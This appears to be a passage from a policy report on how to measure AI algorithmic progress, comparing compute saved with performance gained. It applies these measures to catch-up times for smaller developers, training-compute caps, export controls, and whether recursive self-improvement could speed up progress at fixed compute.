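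Ranking fields by performance gain would require a score that means the same thing in every field. Elo comes closest in games, because a 100-point lead implies roughly the same chance of winning in Go as in chess. A researcher could run old and new programs for both games on one computer and compare the Elo gains. Translation has no Elo rating because it has no opponent. Dividing a gain in BLEU by the gain from doubling compute would remove the unit, but the result is the number of compute doublings saved, which is a measure of compute saved rather than performance gained. The remaining option is to judge how much a gain in one field is worth compared with a gain in another, for example by what people would pay for each.

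A comparison of performance gained at fixed compute would also need results at matching budgets, which the published records often lack. To find the Transformer's gain over Seq2Seq at Seq2Seq's budget, someone would have to train a Transformer with 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and measure its BLEU score. The Transformer that Hernandez and Brown compared with Seq2Seq was trained with a twelfth of that compute, and the larger version they compared with GNMT was trained with a little over half of it.

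## Which questions each measure answers

Most comparisons between fields report compute saved, but some decisions depend on performance gained. A government might use compute saved at a fixed score to estimate when a small company could match today's best model, and performance gained at fixed compute to estimate how good models could become under a cap on training compute.

### The access effect and the performance effect

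Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model that answers both kinds of question. It starts from the developer's budget in dollars, i:

p = f(h(i))

The function h converts dollars into training compute, and f, the method's scaling curve, converts compute into performance p. Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the curve of performance against spending moves up and to the left over time. Pilz and colleagues call the leftward shift the *access effect*, because more developers can afford a given level of performance. They call the upward shift the *performance effect*, because every developer gets more performance for the same money.

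The access effect is a fixed-performance measure, but it also counts savings from cheaper hardware. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The compute a dollar could buy grew about fourfold over those four years, assuming it doubled every two years as usual. Better methods and anything else that lowered the cost account for the remaining factor of about 50.

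In the model, a developer gains a new capability when its performance passes a threshold. The developer with the largest budget passes it first, then a mid-sized company, then an individual. But the leader keeps improving, so by the time the individual passes the threshold, the leader may have capabilities that nobody else has.

Suppose one developer always trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and another with 10²⁴. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that each e-fold of compute adds 0.168 units to their capability index, and that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. The leader would then be 0.77 units ahead, and the follower would reach the leader's present level in about 2.6 years. By then the leader would have gained another 0.77 units, so the gap would be unchanged.

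Leaders have also increased their budgets faster than other developers. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, and a secret method shifts only its owner's curve. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023.

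### When the leader's advantage shrinks

The leader's advantage shrinks as scores approach the task's ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method can hardly raise the leader's score (the performance effect). It can still reduce the compute that everyone else needs to reach that score (the access effect).

Diminishing returns can have a similar effect without a visible ceiling. On the Chinchilla curve, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a loss 0.11 nats lower than one trained with 10²⁴. If better methods multiply the effective compute of both models by 100, the gap falls to about 0.06 nats.

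*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) extends this argument to a leader whose budget keeps growing. It compares a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from the same cheaper chips and better methods. The gap in loss widens at first because the leader's effective compute grows faster. It later shrinks because both models approach the irreducible loss, so the leader's extra compute can reduce its loss only a little further.

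*AI* (2026), a short summary of this work by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that restricting hardware access may not be enough and that governments may also need to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

Whether the gap eventually closes depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that it always does on a metric with an upper limit, such as test accuracy or loss with its sign reversed. On a metric without a limit, the gap may persist or grow. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, as the capability index roughly does, a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year pulls ahead by about 0.21 units every year. After ten years, the lead would be about twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though the gap in loss would have shrunk to less than half its peak.

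Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One gives the agent tasks of a fixed length and wants it to succeed more often. The success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between the leader's model and a cheaper one. The other wants the agent to handle increasingly long tasks and will keep noticing the difference.

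Even a small lead can be valuable in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. Anyone forecasting that the gap will close therefore has to specify which gap they mean and why it matters in that unit.

### How soon smaller developers can reproduce a capability

To estimate how soon smaller developers can reproduce a capability, a researcher needs the compute saving at that capability's level. If the leader used R times as much compute as the follower can afford, and the compute needed falls by a factor of S each year, the wait is

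years = ln R / ln S

The table applies this to three published rates. Threefold is roughly the earlier estimate for language models, sixfold is the central estimate from the capability index, and tenfold is Epoch AI's overall judgement.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Saving of 3× a year | Saving of 6× a year | Saving of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
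| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

A follower with a fixed dollar budget waits less time as chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, the wait falls from the 4.2 years in the table to 3.2.

Catch-up estimates suit this question better than estimates of frontier progress. They should be measured on the relevant capability, since compute savings vary so much between tests. The wait also ends if the leader publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them.

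Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the wait before others can build a model like the leading developer's the *critical period*. During it, governments can learn from that developer what the new model makes possible and prepare defences. For a capability that is dangerous as soon as a model crosses some threshold, the date when others cross it matters more than how far ahead the leader is. One example from Fogelson and colleagues is guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon.

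Defenders who plan to use stronger models against attackers with weaker ones also need to know how much performance each side gets from its own budget. A lead may still not be enough. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

Being able to train a model is also different from being able to run one. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected scores on six tests for more than 5,000 openly available language models. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year, while the scores of Llama models of a given size rose. These are this report's two measures, with model size in place of training compute. Size largely determines what hardware a user needs, but a small model may have taken a lot of compute to train, so the tenfold drop in size doesn't show that training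 compute also fell tenfold.

Puri then simulated how much computation campaigns such as voice-cloning fraud and disinformation would need if they used models with under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures needed more computation than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop that work.

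### How well a cap on training compute holds

A cap on training compute limits developers to a set amount of compute, so its effectiveness depends on how quickly performance rises at that amount. If regulators knew exactly which level of performance was dangerous, they could use either measure, because the best method reaches that level at the cap on the same date that the compute needed for it falls to the cap. Nobody knows the dangerous level in advance, but the performance gain at the cap still shows how much better models are getting under the rule.

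Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that rate held for ten years under the cap, the best model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one trained with about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the methods available at the start. Partly for this reason, the proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms, a step it describes as controversial.

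Forethought argues that a hard cap would work better than the threefold rate suggests, because much of the measured saving came from methods whose advantage grew as budgets grew, and a cap would stop that growth. There would then be less need to ban or monitor research.

Forethought uses a constant-compute rate of one doubling every 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOP, taken from the early version of the LSTM and Transformer study. Over ten years, this rate gives about a 600-fold saving instead of 59,000-fold. Even that may be too high for a cap introduced now because, as Forethought points out, almost all of it came from the switch to Transformers, which developers have already made. On the other hand, 10¹⁸ FLOP is a million times smaller than the proposed cap, and the study didn't measure savings from better data or from training after the main run.

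The released models that Ho, Denain and colleagues compared at similar budgets give a more direct estimate. Near 10²⁴ FLOP, the index rose by about 0.3 units a year. At that rate, developers working under the cap would take about three and a half years to match the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate uses only four to seven models at each budget, and those models may have benefited from larger ones through distillation, synthetic data or experiments at greater scale. A worldwide cap would cut off new help of this kind, so progress under it could be slower.

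Scale-dependence makes the opposite policy, letting training runs keep growing while slowing the search for better methods, harder. Some proposals take this approach, and one that Forethought cites would allow runs to grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought expects researchers to find scale-dependent methods anyway, because the advantage of these methods becomes too large to miss as runs grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers would soon notice.

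Export controls are a different case because they limit one country's compute while others keep scaling. Fogelson and colleagues argue that on metrics with an upper limit, such controls only delay a rival. The formula for the follower's wait gives a rough estimate of the delay in reaching any given level. Cutting a rival's compute tenfold delays it by about two years if the compute needed to reach that level falls threefold a year, and by one year if it falls tenfold.

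### Whether AI could improve rapidly with compute held constant

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, find better training methods, and use the resulting models to find still better ones. If this process sped up without more chips, it would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider performance gained at fixed compute especially important for judging whether this could happen. The gain could be much larger at high levels of compute if the advantage of new methods grows with scale, but their data were too sparse to test whether it does.

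*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme formula to show what could go wrong:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Under the conventional formula, C = A × T, improving A from 10 to 1,000 would raise capability a hundredfold.

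If past methods worked like this, the historical rate of progress would overstate what automated research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. But Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may make new methods worth finding that were useless or undetectable at smaller scales. The historical rate would then be a poor guide, since it could be too high or too low. If an intelligence explosion began when developers could train with 10³² FLOP, automated researchers might find many methods that weren't available at 10²⁷.

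*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the other reply, which economists call *directed technical change*. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to grow. They had little reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, or if someone told an AI system to improve itself on the chips it had, research might shift towards those methods.

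The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, since contestants cut the compute needed to train a tiny model about 30-fold once there was a contest for it. But most of that reduction came from ideas researchers had already developed elsewhere. METR's experiment with AI agents on the same task, described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is less encouraging. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than people's did.

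The paper also estimates how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Its measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the index that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. The required increase in research productivity per index point is

1 / (r × 6.5)

Here r is the ratio of the logarithmic growth of the compute saving to that of research effort, and 6.5 is the index points gained per e-fold of compute. The paper assumes that the compute saving and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1 and the threshold is about 15 percent. It estimates that the recent figure was at most about 9 percent.

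This calculation converts a compute saving into capability, so it assumes that methods help equally at every scale. The paper acknowledges this and cites rates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which it attributes to the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. If the saving grew only 1.5-fold a year once compute stopped growing, r would fall to 0.37 and the threshold would rise to about 42 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for a large but constant budget.

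### One saving applied to every budget

The calculation in *Meek Models* shows how a single rate can mislead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that better methods multiply both developers' effective compute by 2.8 every year. That figure comes from the 2024 language study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and is an average over models whose budgets were growing quickly. The meek developer's $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, and that amount grows only as chips get cheaper.

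Over ten years, a saving of 2.8-fold a year compounds to about 30,000-fold, and the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year compounds to 58-fold. The table keeps the paper's formula for loss, its growth in spending and its 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware. The last column uses 1.5-fold for the small developer and 2.5-fold for the leader.

| Years after the start | Loss gap if both save 2.8× a year (nats) | Loss gap if the small developer saves 1.5× and the leader 2.5× (nats) |
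|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The gap still closes eventually, as Fogelson and colleagues' argument that scale-dependent methods have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget would predict. But it peaks later and higher, and after ten years it is nearly three times as large as the single rate implies. For a government deciding how long it has to prepare, that difference could matter more than the eventual convergence.
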